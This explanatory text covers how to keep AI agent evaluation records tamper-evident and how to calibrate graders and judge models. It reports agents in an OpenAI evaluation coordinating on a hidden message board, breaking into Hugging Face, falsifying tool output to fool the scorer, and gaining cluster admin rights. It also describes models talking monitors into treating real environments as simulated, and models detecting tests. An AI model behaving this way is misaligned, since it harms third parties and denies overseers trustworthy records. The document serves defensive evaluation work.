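Identifiers and accurate clocks can connect the records of a run, but this is of little use if someone could have altered the records afterward. Flight test teams guard against that by keeping a chain of custody, a documented history of who held each record and what they did to it.

### Custody of a flight recording

After a test flight, an instrumentation technician usually removes the recorder's memory cartridge and hands it to the data processing staff with the flight's paperwork. The staff copy the recording, store the original and work from the copy. If a calibration later proves wrong, engineers correct the calibration and reprocess the original recording without editing it.

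Part of this history is stored in the file itself. TMATS, the setup format at the start of an IRIG 106 recording, has fields for whether the recording is an original, when it was copied and by which organisation. Other fields state whether the recording has been modified since the flight and how, for example by removing some channels. An analyst who receives the reduced file then knows to ask for the missing channels.

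Accidents call for stricter rules, because the airline that holds the recorder may be at fault. US regulations require the airline to remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. The airline must also preserve the recorder until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of it.

These rules protect a recording from carelessness and from dishonest people. An agent, unlike an aircraft, may also be able to tamper with its own log, so agent evaluations must also keep the recorder where the agent cannot write.

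Once a vehicle has sent a reading to the ground by telemetry, nothing on board can change it. A harness can protect its record in the same way by sending each event, as soon as it happens, to a machine outside the sandbox, through a service that accepts new entries but has no command for editing or deleting old ones. Neither the sandbox nor any service that the agents share should hold a password for that machine. It also helps if the machine's administrators are not the people whose evaluation it records.

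### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best evidence for this rule comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. The three investigators published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

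OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board in OpenAI's package repository and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

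The agents took an interest in their own transcripts because they believed OpenAI's scorer would read them and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, but the agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

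METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified tool output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests like this one, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

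Some agents realised that they could edit the log files inside their own sandboxes, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. METR detected no case in which an agent changed the authoritative transcript after it was written, so keeping it outside the sandboxes seems to have protected past entries. It didn't protect new ones, because the agents could interfere with a tool's output before it reached the transcript. The harness should therefore also capture tool output at a point the agent can't reach.

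### What the tampering did to the investigation

An investigator normally treats a tool response as a fact and the agent's comments on it as a claim. METR could no longer do that. It had to search every transcript for signs of falsified output, and it had to attach a warning to what it found. Falsified output was also only one of several gaps in the evidence:

| Gap | What METR established | What remained uncertain |
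|---|---|---|
| Falsified tool output | At least 96 transcripts, all small tests | Subtler or larger cases |
| Missing activity | The transcripts hold a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | The rest, some of it lost when sandboxes reset |
| No times for individual actions | Approximate times, checked against 20 exact ones | Small errors in the reconstructed times |
| Late copy of the message board | No sign that agents had managed to edit or delete messages | Changes made shortly before the copy |

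The last gap is that OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, since they had little reason to, but can't rule it out. If a separate recorder had copied each message when it was posted, the agents' later access would not have affected the record.

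METR had one good way to test the transcripts for gaps, which was to compare them with the message board. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test could not detect messages that agents had deleted, because METR sampled only those still on the board.

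Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

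An October 2026 post listed on METR's *Updates* page argues that developers should treat the tools that observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure as those systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Most evaluators currently treat a transcript viewer or log server as a debugging convenience, and may let many people and programs change its contents.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

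Even if the agent can't access the log, a person could still change it. Cryptography can't prevent such changes, but it can make them detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, *H*, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits (32 bytes). The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

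If the harness stored a separate hash for each log entry, someone could delete an entry and its hash together without leaving a trace. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The log of the agent repairing the login system might contain these entries:

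| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits the login code | *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
| 2 | Test output: 1 failed | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| 3 | Agent reports that all tests pass | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

If someone changes "1 failed" to "0 failed", a reviewer who recalculates the hashes will get a different value for *h*₂, and therefore for every later hash. Removing, inserting or reordering entries has the same effect.

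The starting value, *h*₀, can be the hash of the run's number and configuration record, so nobody can pass off the log of a better run as this one's.

### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

Anyone who controls the whole log can still change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent chain. This takes a computer seconds, even for a million entries. Someone could also delete the last thousand entries, and the rest would still be a valid chain.

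The evaluator therefore has to lodge the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party that has no interest in changing the log, such as an auditor, a regulator or a public register. If anyone then rewrites an earlier entry, the final hash won't match the one the outside party holds.

Entries written since the last hash was lodged have no such protection, so the interval between hashes matters. AISI's timeline of its own July incident covers 34.5 hours. Lodging a hash every minute for that long would produce 2,070 hashes, which would take up about 66 kB in total.

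The outsider doesn't need to see the log. A hash reveals nothing useful about a long, unpredictable text, so a company can share one without revealing secrets to the outsider or to anyone who steals it. The outsider should also receive a hash of the register of runs. Otherwise the evaluator could delete an embarrassing run and its entire chain unnoticed.

### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

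A hash chain works poorly when a company is willing to disclose only one entry, because a reader checking entry 3 of a million against the final hash would also need every entry after it. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs.

With eight entries, the harness hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this to get two, then one. The evaluator deposits this last hash, called the root, with the outsider.

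To prove that entry 3 was in the log, the evaluator supplies the entry and three hashes: *a*, the hash of entry 4; *b*, which covers entries 1 and 2; and *c*, which covers entries 5 to 8. The reader then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 3 to get *x* = *H*(*e*₃).
2. Add entry 4 to get *y* = *H*(*x* ‖ *a*), which covers entries 3 and 4.
3. Add entries 1 and 2 to get *z* = *H*(*b* ‖ *y*), which covers entries 1 to 4.
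4. Add the other half of the tree to get the root, *H*(*z* ‖ *c*).

If the result matches the lodged root, entry 3 was in the log at that position and nobody has changed it. The reader learns nothing about the other seven entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries with new ones added at the end. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

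### Signed time stamps

None of these hashes has a date. To add one, the evaluator sends a hash to a time-stamping service, which attaches the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone can verify the signature later, without trusting the evaluator's clock.

The signature proves that the log existed by that time, but the log could be much older. An evaluator could run an agent in March, wait to see the result and present it in June as a new test. The evaluator can rule this out by including in the first entry a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that a public service released that morning. The log must then have been written between the release of the number and the time stamp.

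### Intact is not the same as true

All these methods show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true to begin with. In the 96 transcripts with falsified tool output, the recorder received the false text, so a hash chain would have preserved it and every check would have passed. A proof of which model wrote the responses would also have passed, because the agents' requests were genuine. Detecting the false text requires a separate record of what happened, such as process or network logs recorded outside the agent's reach.

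OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied to METR were unredacted. METR noticed no evidence to the contrary but had no independent way to confirm this. If OpenAI had lodged a hash for each run in July, METR could have checked that it was reading the same transcripts that OpenAI's systems had written at the time. A lodged register would also have shown how many runs there were.

### What outside investigators were allowed to see and publish

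An intact record is useful to the public only if someone outside the company can read it. METR has now had two very different kinds of access, one for its OpenAI investigation and one for its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It began the assessment in August, while the OpenAI investigation was still under way, and the results appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Details of the staffing and interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

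| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident | Pace of the company's research |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Over 11 weeks |
| Staff | Three people | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Internal data, documents and about 15 interviews |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
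| Effect on the published report | No important redactions beyond those described | Majority of the most informative evidence removed |

The Anthropic project took roughly 140 working days and the one at OpenAI took at most 18, but readers can check less of the Anthropic investigation. Much of the difference is probably due to its subject, the speed of research, where the evidence is mostly trade secrets. The OpenAI investigation was about an attack, so its evidence was mostly what the agents did.

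OpenAI limited the investigation in other ways. It planned for two days on site and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then invited it back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search. The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July and seven questions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

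METR also could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the kind of resampling that Anthropic and AISI did after their own incidents.

### The dispute over redaction

In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

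Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The redactions limit how far a reader can test METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. The public evidence centres on a benchmark index. According to Bot Mutiny, that index gives an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of it give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can't see much of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle near the middle of that range. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would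 be especially useful.

Investigators who depend on a company's invitation may be tempted to soften their findings. METR writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced its judgement calls over drafting, editing and redaction at OpenAI, although it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but used free API credits, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts.

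The companies' reasons for withholding information also deserve some weight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public, as well as the company, has an interest in keeping commercially sensitive details confidential. If publishing a training method would speed up every other developer, a report that disclosed it would add to the rapid progress it was meant to warn about.

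Outside custody also carries risks, because every additional organisation that holds a full set of records is another place from which someone could steal them. METR (2026) disclosed in an August security update that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

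Redaction rights have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the main assessment but accepts them as necessary to get it. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

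### Gated access

Under gated access, a company shows the full record to a few outsiders who agree to keep it confidential and publish only their conclusions. METR had this kind of access in its work at Anthropic and, earlier, when it read the unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the redactions.

The value of an inspection depends on its terms. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not have known whether the evidence for a conclusion had been removed. Investigators also need to choose their own sample of runs and to return with further questions. After leaving OpenAI, METR found that it had not brought back some of the reasoning it wanted to quote, and it could not return to confirm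 details of a few episodes.

Having METR as the only outside reader is still a weak check, because the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Byrne's proposal would add a parliamentary committee as a second reader without publishing anything. The committee may lack the expertise to interpret training data, but it could appoint an adviser, and unlike METR, it doesn't rely on Anthropic for future access. Anthropic has already shown METR the evidence, so giving the committee a confidential copy seems to add only a modest risk.

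### Redaction that leaves a trace

Redactions are easier to accept if readers can see where they are. In the OpenAI report, METR marks most deletions in the text. It paraphrases some of the reasoning because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts, and it puts the paraphrases in curly brackets. But under one graph, METR says it may have rounded the counts in a way it is deliberately not describing, so readers can't tell how accurate the graph is.

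A Merkle tree can make such traces verifiable. The evaluator publishes the log with each sensitive entry replaced by its hash. Anyone can still calculate the tree's root and compare it with the one lodged earlier. A match confirms that the visible entries are unchanged, and the hashes show how many entries were withheld.

Short entries need extra protection, because someone could guess them. If a hidden entry gives a number between 1 and 100,000, an attacker can hash all the possibilities and see which one matches. The harness prevents this by adding a long random number, *r*, to every entry before hashing it:

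leaf = *H*(*r* ‖ *e*)

If the evaluator later gives a committee or court the entry and its random number, the recipient can confirm that the text is the original and not a milder version written afterwards. The method also works for a report if its authors divide it into short passages and lodge the root before the company starts redacting. It can't show whether a redaction was justified, so someone still has to read the hidden text.

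### How long to keep the record

A hash can't verify an entry that the evaluator has deleted. The evaluator should set a retention period before the run, based on how long problems take to surface. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 incident until August, so under a six-month limit the transcripts would have been deleted before anyone knew they mattered. A year is a more reasonable minimum. If results support a decision to release a model, the evaluator should keep them for at least as long as the model is in use.

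The retention period should stop running as soon as someone suspects an incident, as it does for an airline when investigators ask it to keep recorder data longer. From then on, nobody should delete anything without the investigators' agreement. This hold should cover the model and the sandbox image as well as the log, because investigators can't resume or resample a run from the log alone.

Keeping every log forever is risky, even though storage is cheap, because logs can contain passwords, working attack code and the personal data of people whom the agents contacted. When the retention period ends, the evaluator can delete the contents but keep the hashes, and add an entry recording who deleted what, when and under which rule. A later investigator can still verify the remaining entries against the lodged root hash and tell a scheduled deletion from one made to hide evidence.

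## Testing the instruments and the judges that read the record

A hash chain preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including any mistakes. Calibration against known inputs can reveal those mistakes, and it works for a judge model much as it does for an accelerometer.

### Calibration in flight test

The Range Commanders Council's *Test Methods for Telemetry Systems and Subsystems* (2012) recommends that engineers calibrate each component in a laboratory, then install the system and check all of it, from sensor to final display, just before, during and immediately after the test.

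The council ranks three ways of supplying the known input, with the best first:

| Method | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the real quantity | A known pressure on a pressure sensor | The whole chain |
| Apply a substitute | An accelerometer turned so that gravity gives it exactly 1 g | The whole chain, in different conditions |
| Replace the sensor's signal | A known voltage fed in where the sensor was | Everything after the sensor |

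In the preferred routine, engineers raise the input from zero to full scale in steps of 10%, then lower it the same way, which gives 21 readings. Going both ways reveals hysteresis, an error in which the reading depends on whether the input rose or fell to its value. The reference equipment should have at most a tenth of the error of the system it checks.

Testing an aircraft's instrumentation can take as long as designing and building it combined, partly because some faults appear only in the aircraft. According to the USAF Test Pilot School, electrical and radio interference is hard to estimate in advance, and only tests in the aircraft can show whether the precautions against it worked. Some vibration sensors need calibration after installation because small differences in the cable change their readings. High accuracy also requires special tests of every component that handles the signal.

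Calibrating an aircraft's instruments may even require dedicated flights. In September 2011, the USAF Test Pilot School flew nine sorties, totalling 17.4 hours, to compare ways of calibrating a single F-16D. The aircraft was a pacer, whose airspeed and altitude readings serve as a reference for other aircraft.

### A scripted run

Agent evaluations depend on many pieces of software, and AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that this leaves a lot of room for bugs. An evaluator can look for these bugs by replacing the model with a short program that returns prewritten replies in the provider's format. The scaffold, sandbox and recorders run as usual, but the evaluator knows every action the recorders should capture.

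For the login task, the script might include these actions:

| Scripted action | What the log should contain | Fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create and delete a file in one command | Both events | The recorder only compares snapshots |
| Print 5,000 numbered lines | Full output, shortened output and a marker | Output disappears without notice |
| Start a five-second background program | A process linked to its tool call | Brief or indirect processes go unrecorded |
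| Try a blocked outside address | A refused connection under the right run | Some traffic bypasses the gateway |
| Add a user to the database, then remove it | Two changes | The log keeps only the final state |
| Return a reply that breaks off halfway | The broken reply and the retry | The log hides failed calls |

The evaluator then compares every channel with the script, including times and identifiers. Extra entries are faults too, because they may belong to another run.

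Performing each action once will reveal a channel that records nothing, but probably not one that misses events occasionally. A recorder that loses 1% of events at random has a 90% chance of capturing all of 10 events, but only a 5% chance of capturing all of 300. The script should therefore repeat actions that take little time and compute hundreds of times. It should also run alongside as many other sandboxes as the real evaluation will use, because recorders lose more events when they are busy.

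Checking during and after the test limits how many runs a fault can affect unnoticed. Suppose the evaluator runs the script before the first real run and again after every 20 runs. If the check after run 60 is the first to fail, runs 41 to 60 are suspect and the earlier ones are probably sound. With a single check at the start, nobody would know about the fault.

The script can't test the connection to the model provider, because it replaces the model. A short run that gives the real model the same list of actions tests that connection. The model may not follow the list exactly, so this run supplements the scripted one.

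### Zero and full scale for the grader

Flight test engineers pay particular attention to an instrument's readings at zero and full scale. For a grader, the equivalents are a run that does nothing and a run that applies the known solution.

The run that does nothing should fail the login task because the system still accepts an empty password. If the run passes, either the tests don't detect the flaw or the grader treats a missing result as a success.

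The evaluator should check that the known solution passes when applied through the agent's own tools, under the same limits on time, memory and network access. Giving the solution straight to the grader tests only the grader. If the solution passes that way but fails through the tools, the environment is at fault. Applying the solution through the tools would probably have exposed the misconfiguration that made one of AISI's earlier cyber evaluations impossible to solve.

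A grader can get both of these right and still misgrade answers that fall between them. The CORE-Bench grader rejected correct answers over rounding differences, and a test with only the official answer would have missed this error. Evaluators therefore also need to test the grader on correct answers in several forms and on some plausible wrong ones.

Evaluators can check for something like hysteresis by grading a run that does nothing, then the known solution, then another run that does nothing. If the last run passes, the solution has left something behind that affects the next run.

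### Cutting the connection

The evaluator should also deliberately disconnect a recorder from the log store for a minute during a scripted run, while the script keeps running. When the connection returns, the recorder should either deliver the missing events with their original times or mark the start and end of the gap.

Numbered entries reveal a gap in the middle of a log, but not one at the end. A log that stops at entry 500 looks the same whether the agent finished or the recorder failed. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short entry that the recorder sends at fixed intervals even when nothing is happening. If it sends one every ten seconds and an alarm sounds after three missed heartbeats, staff will learn of the failure within about 30 seconds.

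The test should continue until somebody receives the alarm and the harness has done what the evaluator's rules require. The harness should probably pause the run in a dangerous cyber evaluation, but flagging the run for later review is enough for an offline coding puzzle.

### Judge models as instruments

A judge model is also a measuring instrument, and evaluators can calibrate it on transcripts that people have already labelled. Sensitivity and specificity describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of runs with a given problem that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of runs without the problem that it does not flag.

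The judge's rubric defines what counts as affected. Evaluators normally revise the rubric after reading some transcripts, so it will fit those transcripts better than new ones. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy on a held-out set, which nobody used to refine the rubric.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, turn common practice into a procedure. They illustrate it with a search for refusals on the hacking benchmark Cybench:

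| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether the scores are valid |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Remove incomplete runs and standardise the rest |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, some of which contain refusals |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals caused failures, and list their signs |
| 5. Develop the detector | Write a rubric with four categories and try it on 10 transcripts, then 20 |
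| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with human ones |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model, or rerun the affected tasks |

Reading the transcripts first kept the researchers from undercounting refusals. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but the transcripts showed that models also refused in other words. In the step 5 trials, the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

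Dubois and colleagues also advise prompting the judge to write an explanation before it gives a label and to cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Human raters should not know the judge's label. An evaluator who changes the judge model has to repeat the whole validation.

### How accurate was the refusal judge?

Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal judge had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused, and chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged runs that are truly affected), and a perfect judge scores 1.

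These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. The researcher who built it also labelled the 400 validation samples, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. The paper names GPT-5 as the validated judge but reports scores for Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model was tested. After seeing the results, the researchers widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable. They then tested the revised judge on the same validation set, which was no longer held out.

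An F1 score also depends on how common the behaviour is. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 would score 0.87 on a set where half the runs show the behaviour, but only 0.63 where about 4% do. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report because they don't change with that proportion, provided the cases are equally hard to judge.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Suppose that judge flags 6% of runs. The flagged runs include real cases and false alarms, so if the true rate is *p*:

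observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *p* = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 runs, about 39 would be affected. The judge would catch 31 of them and wrongly flag 29 of the other 961. Almost half of its flags would be false, even though it judges 97% of unaffected runs correctly.

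When a behaviour is rare, the answer depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 6.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0% |

Evaluators therefore need many human labels on unaffected runs. If people check 100 such runs and find three false alarms, the specificity could plausibly be from 91.5% to 99%, and the corrected rate could be from zero to 6.3%. With 30 false alarms in 1,000 runs, the range for the corrected rate narrows to 2.3% to 5.0%. Uncertainty about the sensitivity and the observed rate would widen both ranges.

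The choice of validation set can also distort the estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the judge first and sampling from each of its categories, so that rare labels appear. If people check all 60 flagged runs in the example and 60 of the 940 unflagged ones, they will confirm 31 cases among the flagged runs. The judge missed only about eight cases in the other 940, so the sample of 60 will usually contain none or one of them. The judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 97% or more, when it is really 80%.

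Each unflagged run in the sample stands for almost 16 others and should count that many times in the calculation. Even with this weighting, finding one more or one fewer missed case would change the estimate greatly, so the evaluator should check several hundred unflagged runs.

The formula corrects a rate, but it can't show which flags are false. Someone still has to read a run before changing its score.

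### Transect and the analyst's choices

An analyst has to choose rubrics, judge models and validation sets. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a series of defensible choices can produce a finding that nobody can reproduce. With two judge models, three rubrics, two units of analysis and two statistical tests, an analyst has 24 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). Analyses of the same logs overlap, so the real chance is lower, but an analyst who tries several and reports only the most interesting one will still mislead readers.

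AISI's *Transect*, the tool for navigating long logs, makes these choices visible. The analyst defines the categories in one file for a whole family of evaluations. *Transect* numbers the model outputs in order and uses those numbers to link each label to its source text. It also stores the judges' settings and individual answers, so someone else can examine an old analysis without rerunning the judges.

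In the trial on a run of almost 13 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. It read each output in full, along with up to three outputs on either side. The five labels for the type of research activity all agreed on 474 outputs (81.7%). Labels for reflecting on progress and interpreting evidence were less stable than the rest.

Agreement of this kind measures repeatability. A judge that misapplies a category can give the same wrong label five times. Suppose one pass has a sensitivity of 80%. A majority vote of five would raise that to 94% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 80% if the judge made the same errors every time. Nobody had collected human labels for this run, so the judge's accuracy on it is unknown. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this and call their analysis descriptive.

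Opus 4.7 was also the agent under test. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. This bias matters less when a judge names an activity than when it rates the activity's quality, but a second judge from another company would have been a useful check. *Transect* supports this, although different models can share the same errors.

By default, *Transect* analyses the earliest successful attempt at a task unless the analyst selects particular attempts, so an inattentive analyst might describe only successes. Its standard method for dividing a run into phases shows the judge at most 300 characters of each message and 300 of the reasoning. The trial used a custom method that avoided this limit.

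*Transect* can also replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If the judge's labels change, the judge was probably responding to the names. *Transect* displays a warning when repeated passes agree less than 80% or more than 95% of the time, because very high agreement doesn't prove that the rubric is good.

The simplest protection is for the analyst to commit to a rubric, judge and statistical test before looking at the runs that will support the claim. Where several choices are reasonable, the analyst can report the result under each.

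### When the agent persuades the monitor

A calibration holds only if new transcripts are like the ones in the validation set. Unlike an accelerometer on an aircraft, a judge model reads reasoning from the agent it is measuring, and the agent can use that reasoning to argue for a particular score.

Anthropic's new offline monitors, which look for sabotage and extremely reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents, but there were too few incidents overall to estimate the monitors' sensitivity.

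METR had similar trouble when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the Hugging Face transcripts, because the model's reviews often adopted the agent's point of view.

This kind of error also undermines the rate correction. Suppose the judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 on the validation set but only 0.40 on a new model whose reasoning explains away the evidence. If the judge flags 6% of the new model's runs, the formula, which uses the validation sensitivity, will give a rate of 3.9%, but the true rate will be about 8.1%.

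Evaluators can test for the problem by including persuasive transcripts in the validation set. They might take runs with known harmful actions, add reasoning that excuses those actions, and measure how much the monitor's sensitivity falls. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can test their monitors on it.

A second judge could read only the actions and tool responses. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of its tool responses as coming from real systems when they saw each one on its own, which suggests that a judge might have done better without the surrounding reasoning. But the reasoning also reveals a lot of misbehaviour, so it seems better to use both kinds of judge and send their disagreements to a person.

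### Overhead and time limits

Recording can also change the run, because recorders use processor time and may slow the agent's tools. There is little direct evidence of how this affects scores. The nearest is a case cited by Kirgis and colleagues, in which small gains in efficiency produced large differences in accuracy because time limits were interrupting runs. Under such limits, a recorder that slows an agent slightly should lower its accuracy.

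With a 30-minute limit, a recorder that slows runs by 3% stops any run that would otherwise have taken more than about 29 minutes and 8 seconds. If 2% of runs would have passed in those last 52 seconds, the recorder lowers the score by two points. If few runs come close to the limit, the score barely changes.

To detect such an effect by comparing scores with and without the recorder, an evaluator would need many runs. At a pass rate of around 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference requires about 9,800 runs in each condition. It takes much less work to time the scripted run with the recorder on and off, since its actions are identical each time, and then count how many real runs ended close to the limit.

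### Agents that notice the test

An agent may also behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, and the harness can provide clues. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages shown to the model included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues report that researchers discovered this only later. Recorders could leave similar clues, such as a monitoring program in the list of running processes.

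There is fairly strong evidence that models respond to such clues, although most of it comes from simulations and from what models write. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told its operators wouldn't read the answer. AISI's researchers had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation too often.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the 30% figure to predict real-world behavior. On a real network, the models might have held back, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated, as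 Mythos 5 did.

A model that detects a test may behave worse than usual because nothing appears to be at stake, or better because someone appears to be watching, so evaluators can't assume the bias runs in one direction.

Dubois and colleagues provide an example detector that looks for signs that a model suspects a test, and records whether those signs appear only in its reasoning. The detector can find only suspicions that the model writes down, and the researchers list detecting evaluation awareness as an open problem. A more direct method is to change one clue at a time, for example by renaming the benchmark folder or hiding the monitoring program, and rerun the same tasks. If the agent's behaviour changes, the clue was affecting the result, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

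## What current evaluation harnesses record and leave out

Evaluators can calibrate only the channels that their harness records. Few evaluators build a harness from scratch, so the defaults of a handful of popular ones largely determine what reviewers can find out later.

Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, reached version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026. For each benchmark, it writes a log of the settings, the messages and events of every run, and the scores.

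Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench and now runs that benchmark. As of September 2026, Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes a separate folder for each run, holding the settings, transcript and grader's output. Transcripts use Harbor's Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), now at version 1.8.

The standard SWE-bench harness starts only after the agent has finished. It applies the agent's patch to the project, runs the tests in a container, and stores the test output and the verdict. It keeps no record of how the agent arrived at the patch. The agent logs on the benchmark's leaderboard come from the entrants' own scaffolds.

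The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has a harness that runs many scaffolds on many benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues used it to run and log their τ-Bench study. HAL collects model calls through Weave, a separate logging tool. Its other channels depend on the benchmark and scaffold, so HAL doesn't fit into one column of the table below.

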